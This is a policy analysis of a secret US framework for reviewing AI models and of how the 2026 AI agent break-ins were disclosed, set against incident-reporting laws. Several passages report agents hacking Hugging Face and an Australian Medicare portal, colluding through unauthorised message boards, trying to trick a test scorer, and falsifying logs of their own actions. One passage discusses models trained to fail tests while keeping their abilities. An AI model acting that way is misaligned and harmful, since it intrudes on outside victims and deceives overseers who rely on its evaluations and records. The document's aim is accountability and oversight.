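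This reason fits the draft order of 24 May well. The draft came before the decision and includes lawyers' discussion, and anyone can read the order Trump eventually signed. But withholding the draft keeps the legal reasoning hidden. In November the Justice Department relied on the same three privileges to withhold a memorandum on whether the president could accept a jet from Qatar. Common Dreams' *'Americans Have Every Right to Know'* quotes an unnamed White House official calling the move "standard procedure". A requester who wants to know why the administration thinks something is legal should expect a long fight. The people seeking the jet memorandum had been waiting about a year and a half.

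The framework is different because it is what officials decided. In *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1975), the Supreme Court considered memoranda in which the general counsel of the National Labor Relations Board told regional offices whether to bring a case against an employer or union. The Court held that the agency had to release memoranda that ended a case, because they were final decisions, but could withhold those that told an office to go ahead, because they were part of preparing for litigation. Publishing a final decision does little harm to candour, because the debate is over and the agency has adopted the result. The public also has a much stronger interest in the rules officials apply than in the ideas they rejected. Lawyers call these rules an agency's "working law", and Exemption 5 does not protect them.

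A White House official had already called the framework complete, although officials were still considering changes when they showed it to companies. The government could cite those possible changes to argue that the framework is not final, but most final rules can also be changed later.

Another reply is that a voluntary framework isn't law, because a developer can ignore it, whereas the board's memoranda settled whether a complaint would go forward. This is a better argument, but it is uncertain whether a court would accept it. The framework presumably tells officials how to treat a developer that volunteers, such as how to decide whether its model is covered and who may use the model during the review. Those instructions look like working law even if no company has to take part.

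The companies' involvement also weakens the government's case for withholding the text. Exemption 5 covers memoranda within or between agencies, but officials showed this one to outsiders. In a 2001 water-rights case, the Supreme Court refused to extend the exemption to outside groups that had advised an agency while pursuing their own interests. AI developers that comment on the rules for reviewing their own products are in much the same position.

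The presidential communications privilege is the hardest reason to dismiss, because it can cover final documents as well as drafts. But it exists to protect the president's discussions with close advisers, and several agencies wrote the framework for use with private companies. In 2013 a federal judge in Washington ordered the release of a presidential directive on global development that the Obama administration had tried to withhold under this privilege. The directive was unclassified, and officials had already distributed it widely. The framework looks similar if it is also unclassified.

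That proviso matters because the working-law rule defeats only Exemption 5. A court could agree that the framework is a final set of rules that officials apply every month and still let the government withhold it as classified.

### The security case for secrecy

The government could lose in court and still be right that publication is dangerous. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations* reported the White House's argument that parts of the evaluation need to remain secret and that national security tests could contain classified information. This argument is serious, and the tests are the clearest example.

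A test of hacking ability may ask a model to exploit real, unrepaired flaws, so publishing it would reveal those flaws to criminals. Publication would also make the test less reliable, because developers could train a model on the questions. The usual worry is that they will do this to raise scores. Here, a high score means up to a month of government access before trusted partners get the model, so a developer might prefer to train it to fail the questions while keeping the ability being tested.

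Publishing a precise threshold could cause similar problems. Suppose a model counts as covered if it completes 12 of 20 simulated break-ins. A developer could stop improving its model at 11 and release it without a review. A foreign intelligence service would also learn how much skill the NSA considers dangerous, and might infer which defences the agency expects to hold. Details of where officials store an unreleased model and who can access it would be useful to anyone trying to steal it.

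Another argument for withholding the framework is flexibility. Officials are learning how to review these models as they go. If they published the framework, companies would treat it as a promise and lobbyists would contest every revision, so officials might be slower to correct a mistake.

Secrecy can be harmful even for the tests, because outsiders cannot find errors in them. Aya Ibrahim, a senior fellow at the AI Now Institute, complained in the institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* that the public can't scrutinise "the quality or the relevance of the benchmarks". Training to a test is also not always bad. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) compares AI testing with the government's crash tests for cars, whose results officials share with the public. A car designed to survive a known crash is safer, at least in that kind of crash.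 Likewise, a developer reduces the danger if it removes a model's hacking skills to stay below a threshold, rather than just hiding them. Officials can guard against such hiding by keeping the test questions secret while publishing the rules.

So the security argument covers test questions, probably the exact threshold, and the details of storage and access. It is much weaker for the other things that a seven-page framework is likely to contain:

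- **Definitions.** A developer has to know roughly what a covered model is before it can offer one for review. The definition that attendees described to reporters would not help an attacker do anything.
- **Procedures.** The name of the office that receives a model and the list of officials who must agree on a result are ordinary administrative facts.
- **Time limits.** The published order already contains the 30-day limit. A deadline for the government's reply would be no more sensitive.
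- **Appeals.** No attacker benefits from knowing how a developer can contest a decision. If the framework has no appeal procedure, publication would reveal the gap, but the 2009 order forbids officials from classifying information to prevent embarrassment.

Officials sometimes reply that harmless facts become dangerous in combination. This can be true, as when a delivery date and a building's address together reveal where a valuable model is. But the argument could justify withholding almost any document, so the government should have to show which facts combine and what danger they create together. It is difficult to think of such a danger for provisions on deadlines and appeals.

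It is also possible that the seven pages contain hardly anything dangerous, since the test questions and the threshold may be in other documents.

### Publishing part of the framework

FOIA requires agencies to release any part of a record that they can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. In its request, Protect Democracy cited a 1977 decision that requires an agency to explain how much of a document is exempt and how the exempt material is distributed through it. The claim that nothing in the framework is separable is hard to believe, because any sentence that repeats the published order is already public and releasing it could hardly harm anyone.

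A redacted text is one of several compromises, which would help different forums.

| Measure | Forum it mainly serves | What that forum could do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redacted text | Courts, companies, the press | Check conduct against the exact wording | Officials choose what to black out, unless a judge reviews it |
| Unclassified summary | Customers and voters | Understand the scheme in outline | Too loose to prove a breach |
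| Confidential access | Legislators and auditors | Question officials about the full text | They cannot tell the public what they read |
| Delayed publication | Later legislatures and other developers | Learn from past reviews | Too late for anyone affected now |

For the framework itself, redaction seems clearly the best of these options. It has few drawbacks, and the threshold could be blacked out if the framework includes it at all. Delayed publication suits the names of trusted partners, since early access stops being valuable once everyone can use the model. Officials could publish each list of partners six months after a model's general release, although developers might still object that rivals would learn who their customers are.

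Confidential access suits the classified tests. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch an error. Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and technical staff, and they do not depend on AI developers for money. However, they do depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They could well spot a badly designed test but might hesitate to accuse their sponsor of favouring a company. Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, which would give a rejected hospital or software firm a basis for challenging the decision without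 requiring officials to reveal any names.

A public summary needs an office willing and able to write it. The obvious candidate is the government's AI testing centre, but it has stopped publishing its research. According to the Associated Press, it also has no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped.

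### Who wants the text, and what Congress can do

Groups that agree on little else want the framework published. Stan notes that the left-right coalition's September letter to the White House is itself public. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) lists Josh Becker, a California state senator, and Justin Hendrix, the editor of Tech Policy Press, among the lawsuit's supporters. Protect Democracy's lawyers told the court that California's legislature was voting on AI standards without having seen the federal framework, so it could not know whether the two would conflict.

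The White House can ignore a letter, and until recently it could also ignore requests from most Democrats in Congress. *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (The Korea Times, 2026) reported that in late October two senior House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, asked the White House to preserve records of the president's exchanges with AI chatbots and to give them a closed-door briefing by 11 November. The request had nothing to do with the framework, but it shows the limits of being in the minority, since they could not compel a briefing.

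*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in the November election, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. From January, they will run the committees, which can issue subpoenas (legal orders to produce documents or testify). FOIA's exemptions do not apply to Congress, so a committee would not have to argue about working law or customer lists.

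The president could still claim executive privilege. A committee can respond by holding an official in contempt, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, and it is unlikely to prosecute someone for obeying the president. The committee can also sue, but that is slow. The House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Donald McGahn, a former White House counsel, in April 2019 and did not get to question him until June 2021. Several generations of AI models could go through the review in that time.

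A committee might do better to subpoena the companies. The government sent its messages about trusted partners to AI developers, so the developers should have copies, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reportedly received a draft of the framework. Executive privilege belongs to the president, so a company can't claim it on its own behalf. A nondisclosure agreement would not normally excuse a company from a subpoena either. Some developers might welcome a subpoena, because it would let them discuss terms they had agreed to keep quiet about. If the documents really are classified, only members and cleared staff could receive them, and the committee could not easily publish the rules.

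Congress could also pass a law that requires publication. Trump could veto it, and Democrats are well short of the 290 House votes and 67 Senate votes needed to override him. They would have a better chance if they attached the requirement to something the administration wants, such as renewal of the 2015 cybersecurity law. An administration official said in July that GOLD EAGLE would be "fundamentally challenged" if Congress did not renew that law, so legislators could offer renewal in return for the framework's text. This would work only while Congress is extending the law for short periods. The House has put a ten-year renewal into its version of the annual defence bill, which would end the opportunity if enacted.

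As a last resort, a member who has obtained the text could read it aloud in Congress. The Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say there. Senator Mike Gravel relied on this protection in 1971, when he read parts of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, into a subcommittee's record. Other members could still punish a colleague who read out a classified text, and few have been willing to take that risk.

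It is far from certain that any committee will spend time on a seven-page document. Senator Ed Markey joked that Democrats would have to "plant new forests" for their subpoenas, and many subjects will compete for them. Lau and colleagues list some that Democrats and outside groups expect to pursue, including exports of Nvidia's chips to China, the government's use of AI for surveillance, and AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents. They do not mention the framework by name, but it could come up in the promised inquiries into the White House's ties with industry.

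## How the AI incidents of 2026 became known

Even an outsider who had the full text of the US framework would need evidence of what developers and their models do. In 2026 much of that evidence came from incidents, in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside its authorised limits. The best-known incidents involved AI agents, models that can use software tools and carry out long tasks on their own. During tests or training runs, agents from several developers broke into other people's computer systems, apparently without anyone intending it.

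Judging how well disclosure worked requires four dates for each incident: when it happened, when the developer found out, when the developer told the victim, and when the public heard. Delays in the table are measured from the first day of the incident, and the Medicare dates are in Australian time.

| Case | Event | Developer found out | Developer told the victim | Public disclosure | Who disclosed first | Event to notice | Event to public disclosure |
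|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | The victim | 9 days | 5 days; 10 for OpenAI's role |
| OpenAI agent, Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September | The Australian government | 83 days | 97 days |
| Anthropic models, three organisations | From April | Not established | Not established | 30 July | The developer | Not established | 91 to 120 days for the earliest |
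| Google's Gemini, three companies | May | Not established | Not established | By September | The press | Not established | About three to five months |

Meta also had a case in August, but its dates are too uncertain for the table.

OpenAI gave notice of the Medicare breach 83 days after it happened, and the public learned of it after 97 days. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026), a timeline based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, puts the breach at 4 to 5 a.m. on 19 June and the notice at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, when it was still 9 September in California. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* gives dates 84 days apart, 18 June and 10 September, because it uses the American date for the breach and the Australian date for the notice. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*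 (2026) appeared late on 23 September by universal time, which was the morning of 24 September in Australia, 97 days after the breach.

### Hugging Face: the victim went first

The first public account of the July attack was Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published three days after the attack ended. The company, which hosts AI models and datasets, wrote that an autonomous agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure. It had reported the attack to law enforcement but did not know which model powered the agents.

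At first, OpenAI did not know the source of the attack either. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI wrote that it had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer, to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's research systems. Staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already done so, which made OpenAI realise that the two companies were probably investigating the same attack (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day and the public the next day.

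OpenAI's disclosure was quick, but it is weak evidence of how willing the company is to disclose. By the time OpenAI knew, Hugging Face had already published an account of the attack and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. It might well have traced the attack to OpenAI without help.

Counting from 11 July also makes OpenAI look better than it should, because its staff had seen earlier signs of trouble. According to its report, an internal team noticed around 26 May that an agent was exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June an alert led responders to a test in which agents were communicating in a similar way, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal system. The responders took the system offline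 and made fixes, but OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, four days before the attack on Hugging Face began.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described this as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI conceded that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It made its public statement 56 days after 26 May.

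### Medicare: the developer told an agency and the prime minister told the public

In June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare, and retrieved some non-public files. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that OpenAI had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach while in New York for the UN General Assembly and complained about how long OpenAI had taken to report it.

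The 97 days before his announcement divide into three periods:

- **Up to 54 days when apparently nobody knew.** Services Australia had not detected the breach. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, in a review of "billions" of past agent runs that the company began after the Hugging Face attack.
- **At least 29 days when OpenAI knew and Australia did not.** Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles met Sam Altman about a week before the notice, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. It is unclear whether Altman had heard of the breach by then.
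- **14 days when the government knew and the public did not.** OpenAI had emailed an address meant for security tips from the public, and nobody at Services Australia looked at the message for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email.

OpenAI is therefore responsible for the largest avoidable delay, but not for the whole delay. Its email lengthened the last period by describing the matter as a "security vulnerability". Services Australia's staff understandably began by checking whether the vulnerability was real, which took until 15 September. The tabled documents also show that government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready.

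OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later gave a parliamentary committee the believable explanation that people had been "thinking about this as a technical situation" and wanted to contact their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. He also said that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training and had told the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours. If the 48-hour figure is correct, the company has cut its delay from months to days, but KBC attributed the figure only to Kwon.

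The government's first account was not fully reliable either. The day the news broke, Marles said the agent's contact with three other websites appeared "entirely normal", as Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported. One of the three belonged to the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. According to Information Age's later timeline, the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from the institute before it turned to Medicare. Marles may not have known this in September, but the impression he gave was corrected only because a senator requested documents.

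### Anthropic, Google and Meta

Anthropic is the clearest example of a developer disclosing incidents before anyone else did. On 30 July it announced that three of its models had broken into real organisations during misconfigured tests, with the earliest break-in in April (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). Reuters reported that Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident in September.

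The timing suggests that OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the Australian committee that the company had reviewed "hundreds of millions of transcripts" after the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic published within nine days of OpenAI's statement, which is fast if that review uncovered the three cases. In that case, Anthropic had also gone about three months without noticing the earliest breach.

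Google's case became public through the press, and Google reportedly confirmed it only afterwards, in September. Few details are available. According to *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, on the Ukrainian site bzh.life, Google's Gemini model gained access to the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test in May. Anthropic's incidents began earlier, in April, so Google's was not the first to happen, though the site calls it the first known case of an AI leaving a controlled test and entering real systems by itself.

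Without discovery dates for Google and Meta, it is impossible to say whether each company withheld what it knew or was as slow to notice as the others. A developer that reports a breach in September after finding it in August has behaved very differently from one that has known since May.

### What outside investigators added

Only the Hugging Face attack has had a published outside investigation. OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study how the agents behaved. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), METR and Redwood's 91-page report came out on the same day as OpenAI's 37-page one.

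The outsiders contributed mainly by explaining what the agents were doing. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

METR also revised OpenAI's account of why it happened. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models had broken in to obtain the solutions to a hacking test. METR concluded that the agents already had a way to produce the answers and were mostly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked, so they could trick it into accepting their answers. This is more worrying for anyone who relies on test results, because agents that try to fool the scorer may make a failed test look like a pass, whereas a developer can replace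 a stolen answer key. Some agents also experimented with falsifying the records of their own actions. METR found such entries in about 7% of the transcripts, all small trials that were easy to spot.

OpenAI had named GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use, alongside an unreleased research model. Greenblatt (2026), Redwood's member of the outside team, estimated in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that Sol accounted for only roughly 5% of the activity.

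They gave less information about whether the attack was a one-off. OpenAI called it an "outlier scenario" that arose from a rare combination of circumstances, and METR's terms excluded the question of a broader pattern. However, several OpenAI researchers told METR that the models involved had tended to set up unauthorised message boards, the behaviour that led to the attack, since at least May.

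OpenAI's report covers the matters most relevant to its own accountability, including the warnings it missed, how quickly it responded and how it plans to prevent a repeat. METR's remit excluded these matters, as well as checking the report's claims, and METR did not see the report before publication. The security firm CrowdStrike validated key findings, but OpenAI had retained it to assist its lawyers. The public therefore has to rely on OpenAI's own account of what its staff knew in May, June and early July. The admissions are fairly credible because they are embarrassing, but nobody independent has checked whether they are complete.

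### How much the investigators could see

Three people, two from METR and one from Redwood, worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits. They had agreed with the company on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had requested. OpenAI also set the period in scope, 26 June to 13 July, but almost all the transcripts they saw were from 7 July or later.

Within those limits, the investigators had good access. They received about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, received a copy of the main message board, and spoke with nine researchers in some depth. OpenAI had at first given them only about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. It invited them back and supplied a much larger set only after they pointed out the gaps. METR estimates that the larger set covered a bit over 90% of the relevant activity on the message board.

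There were four notable restrictions and weaknesses:

- The investigators could not run the research model that did most of the hacking. OpenAI said it had locked the model away from its own researchers as well.
- They could request data from OpenAI's systems but could not search those systems themselves.
- OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general terms of the engagement. METR says that nothing important to its conclusions is missing, except where the report notes it.
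- There was too much text for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. Sol had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it misled them.

METR took no fee, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Its investigators acknowledged that while drafting the report, they were aware that harsh findings might discourage other developers from inviting outside investigators, and that this influenced some of their judgement calls. They stand by their conclusions, but investigators who depend on developers' invitations have a reason to be lenient even when they aren't paid.

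In Bovens's terms, OpenAI gave an account to a forum that could question it and judge the answers. But OpenAI had chosen the forum and agreed to its questions, and the forum could not impose consequences. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* wanted the access and editorial independence that the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes, would have. METR also wants more than it got here. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, it thinks a full inquiry should trace misbehaviour to a model's training and test whether the developer's fixes would work, which could take weeks or months. It also supports narrower investigations that establish basic facts sooner, as the six days at OpenAI did.

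### Pauses, hearings and inquiries

The developers imposed the fastest consequences on themselves. By 25 July OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the research model behind the attack. Axios reported that in August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models. The Associated Press reported a broader pause in September, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident in its additional safeguards, a condition that only OpenAI can judge. Anthropic's release pause followed on 30 November.

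Australia has gone furthest among governments. It set up a taskforce in September, and on 6 October a parliamentary committee questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google in Sydney. Altman declined to attend and sent Kwon, who apologised. The Straits Times reported that Kwon promised to notify victims immediately, even with partial information. While it lasted, the hearing held OpenAI to account fairly fully, because the committee chose its own questions and OpenAI had to answer them in public.

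On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of the government's review, including a new regulator and compulsory reporting by AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic had told parliament they would welcome a reporting law and acknowledged that notification was still voluntary, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027.

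OpenAI will probably not be punished in Australia. HeadTopics reported that the agent had broken no existing law, but the federal police said they were not investigating because nobody had formally reported a crime. The government was the victim, so it could presumably have filed a report. Albanese called the hack minor, and his government wants to attract American AI investment, which may be why it preferred an apology and a new law.

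The American inquiries have produced less public information. On 30 September an official at the Federal Trade Commission confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. The incidents may not have prompted that investigation, because Axios reported that it had started before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. In September Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened a separate inquiry into OpenAI over that attack. Neither inquiry is known to have produced findings. Hawley will be in the minority from January, so he will probably need Democratic support to compel OpenAI to produce documents.

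### The incidents that nobody has reported

We know about the incidents in the table because people noticed and disclosed them. The table leaves out any incidents that went unnoticed or undisclosed, and there is no good way to estimate how many there are.

Detection depends heavily on luck and resources. Hugging Face found its intruder with an AI-assisted monitoring system, then used another AI model to work through more than 17,000 recorded events. A small business probably could not have done this. Services Australia's round-the-clock security centre missed the Medicare breach, which became known only because OpenAI searched its old records. OpenAI told the Australian committee that its review goes back to November 2025, so it may miss earlier incidents.

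Comparing developers by their number of known incidents would therefore be a mistake. OpenAI has the most in the table, but it has also searched billions of runs, and a developer that never searched would have none. Anthropic's statement that it found no Australian breaches is more informative than saying nothing, because Anthropic says it searched for them, but outsiders can't repeat the search.

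The delays in the table are also biased toward short ones, because the table can only include incidents that have become public. If another agent had broken into another portal on 19 June and the break-in was still secret on 1 December, the delay would already be 165 days, longer than any in the table, and nobody outside would know to count it. The typical delay is therefore probably longer than in the known cases.

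Some incidents have been only partly disclosed. In an update of 28 July, OpenAI said that its models had used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services during the Hugging Face attack, and "a few accounts" during other tests. It said it would notify the owners of the services directly. OpenAI's technical report calls one of the services "Organization 1", and that service's customers can't tell from that name whether they were affected.

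## What the reporting laws count as an incident, and whom they inform

In 2026 OpenAI largely decided for itself what to tell Hugging Face, Australia and the public about its agents' break-ins, and when. California and the European Union already had laws on reporting AI incidents, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. All four require reports to officials, but none requires a developer to tell the victim.

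### Reporting, notifying, disclosing and investigating

People use "incident reporting" for four different acts:

- Reporting means giving an authority an account of the incident, which it may keep confidential.
- Notifying means telling the people or organisations affected, so that they can change passwords, check their records or see a doctor.
- Disclosing means publishing an account that anyone can read.
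- Investigating means finding out what happened and why, ideally with the power to demand evidence.

Each can happen without the others. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the July attack four days before OpenAI notified the company. METR investigated the same attack at OpenAI's invitation, with no authority involved. A developer could report a break-in to a state office the day it found out, and the hacked company might never hear about it.

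The kind of disclosure that matters most depends on who needs the information. A victim needs quick notice, even without an explanation of why the model acted as it did, while a regulator that wants to prevent a repeat needs the explanation and can wait a few weeks for it. Mackenzie Arnold, head of US policy at the legal research institute LawAI, said at an August event on the recent incidents that voluntary reports from AI companies had "proven insufficient" (LawAI, 2026). Arnold wanted mandatory reporting and the ability to investigate serious incidents, but existing laws mostly provide just the reporting.

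### The four laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, covers developers of "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The act gives no start date, so it took effect on 1 January 2026 under California's default rule.

New York's RAISE Act is similar to California's law. The legislature rewrote it this year through the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which the governor signed on 27 March. The law firm Wiley, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), noted that the rewrite aligned some key definitions with California's but kept a much shorter reporting deadline. The reporting duty is now in state law as the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026). Illinois followed with SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which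 Capitol News Illinois described as modelled on similar bills in New York and California. All three states define a "critical safety incident" in almost the same words.

The EU's AI Act uses a different term, "serious incident", and requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report these incidents without undue delay. Such models are roughly the most capable on the European market, and the Act presumes that a model is one of them if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American threshold. The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's Code of Practice sets the deadlines in days. Developers may follow the Code or show in some other way that they comply with the Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code in 2025, and Meta refused.

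| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | EU, AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
| What counts | Death or injury from tampering with or theft of a model's weights, or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk that comes true; a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | Same | Same | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; infringement of fundamental-rights rules; under the Code, also serious cybersecurity breaches |
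| What starts the clock | Discovering the incident | Determining that it occurred, or learning enough for a reasonable belief | Learning enough for a reasonable belief | Becoming aware of the model's involvement |
| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risk | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risk | Code: 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for other harm |
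| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent risk, a suitable authority such as the police | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; same for imminent risk | Emergency management agency and attorney general; same for imminent risk | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| What stays confidential | The incident reports | The incident reports | The incident reports | The incident reports, under the Act's confidentiality rules |
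| What comes out | Yearly anonymised summary, from 2027 | Yearly anonymised summary, from 2028 | Yearly anonymised summary, by January 2029 | No routine publication of incidents |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
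| In force in December 2026 | Yes | No; starts 1 January 2027 | No; starts 1 January 2027 | Yes; the Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026 |

### Who gets to read a report

All three states exempt the incident reports from their public records laws. The California Legislature justified this by finding that such reports could "threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". That is a good reason to keep a report secret until the flaw it describes is fixed. But the exemption has no end date, and the Legislature's finding is a poor reason to keep a report secret five years later.

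The yearly summaries will combine incidents and leave out names. In each state, the responsible office must send its summary to the governor and legislators. The acts do not expressly require the office to publish it, though such documents are normally public. A reader might learn that developers reported four incidents in a year, but not which developers reported them or whether one was an attack the reader had already heard about.

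In California and Illinois, the attorney general or the receiving agency may choose to pass full reports to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, but must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security when doing so. A legislative committee might therefore obtain a report and call in the developer, which would give the developer a proper forum to answer to. New York's office has similar discretion to pass reports on. It can also adopt rules requiring more reporting or publication, including about what happened after an incident, so New York could move towards public disclosure without passing another law.

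These acts give victims only a way to file a report themselves. Any member of the public may do so in the three states, so Hugging Face could have reported the July attack to California. But the office must review developers' reports, whereas it "may" review those from the public. Ordinary data-breach laws don't help victims much either, because they usually require whoever held the data to notify people. If an AI agent steals a hospital's records, the hospital has to tell its patients, but it must first notice the theft, which the developer may have known about for weeks.

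### How much harm makes an incident

Most of the American definition of an incident depends on someone being hurt. A developer that loses control of a frontier model must report it if even one person breaks a wrist as a result. Property damage counts only as part of a "catastrophic risk", which requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A developer would therefore not have to report a loss of control that caused $900 million in damage, provided the model injured no one and did not deceive the developer.

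These states don't require developers to report the theft of a frontier model's weights either, unless someone is killed or injured as a result. The EU's Code gives a developer five days to report that weights have leaked, even if nobody has used them yet. This is probably the most important difference between the two definitions, because a report is of little use once someone has been injured.

California's SB 53 defines "critical safety incident" more broadly in its chapter protecting employees who raise safety concerns than in its reporting duty. The employee chapter includes theft of model weights that causes "damage to, or loss of, property", words that the reporting duty leaves out. A court would probably take the omission as deliberate.

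The EU AI Act's list of outcomes that make an incident serious omits cybersecurity breaches, but the Code adds them. Developers that signed the Code have promised to report breaches, but one that did not sign could argue that a hack with no serious consequences falls outside the Act. The Commission could reply that a serious hack nearly always damages property or exposes personal data, whose protection is a fundamental right under EU law. It is hard to predict which side would win.

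### When the clock starts

The event that starts the reporting period may matter more than the gap between California's 15 days and New York's 72 hours, which lawyers have drawn attention to. California's period starts on "discovering the critical safety incident", so a developer that is still working out what happened can say that it has not discovered one yet. In Illinois, the period starts when the developer has learned enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, which is harder to put off.

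New York's version is ambiguous about when the 72-hour reporting period starts. It can run from "a determination" that an incident has occurred, or from when the developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief that one has. If the developer could choose the later of the two, it could delay the deadline by not reaching a determination. The sensible reading is that the earlier one counts, but S. 8828 does not say so explicitly.

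OpenAI's staff saw warning signs between late May and early July. If those events met the definition of an incident at all, a reasonable-belief rule might have required OpenAI to report them before the attack on Hugging Face. Under California's rule, OpenAI could more easily have argued that it had not discovered an incident until 20 July.

A reporting deadline doesn't help until someone notices the incident, and the Medicare breach went unnoticed for up to 54 days. The American acts address detection only indirectly, by requiring developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. California already requires this, New York will from January, and Illinois will from 2028. The EU's Code is more specific. Its signatories agree to look for signs of incidents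 in police reports, news stories, social media, research papers and incident databases, and to tell users and other outsiders how to report one.

### Who investigates, and who pays

The state offices must "review" the reports they receive. None of the three acts expressly lets them interview a developer's staff or search its logs, though an attorney general who suspects a violation can usually demand documents under other powers. The reports can also contain little detail. A California report must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies as an incident, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of the model.

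In Europe, the developer investigates its own incident and reports what it finds. The first report under the Code covers the harm, the victims, the chain of events and the developer's response. Updates are due at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report is due within 60 days of its resolution. The final report includes an analysis of root causes, with the inputs to the model and the safeguards that failed. It should also include any related pattern of "near misses", in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. Since August the Commission has been able to demand further information and access to the model. Of the four schemes, this one comes closest to letting an authority check a developer's account.

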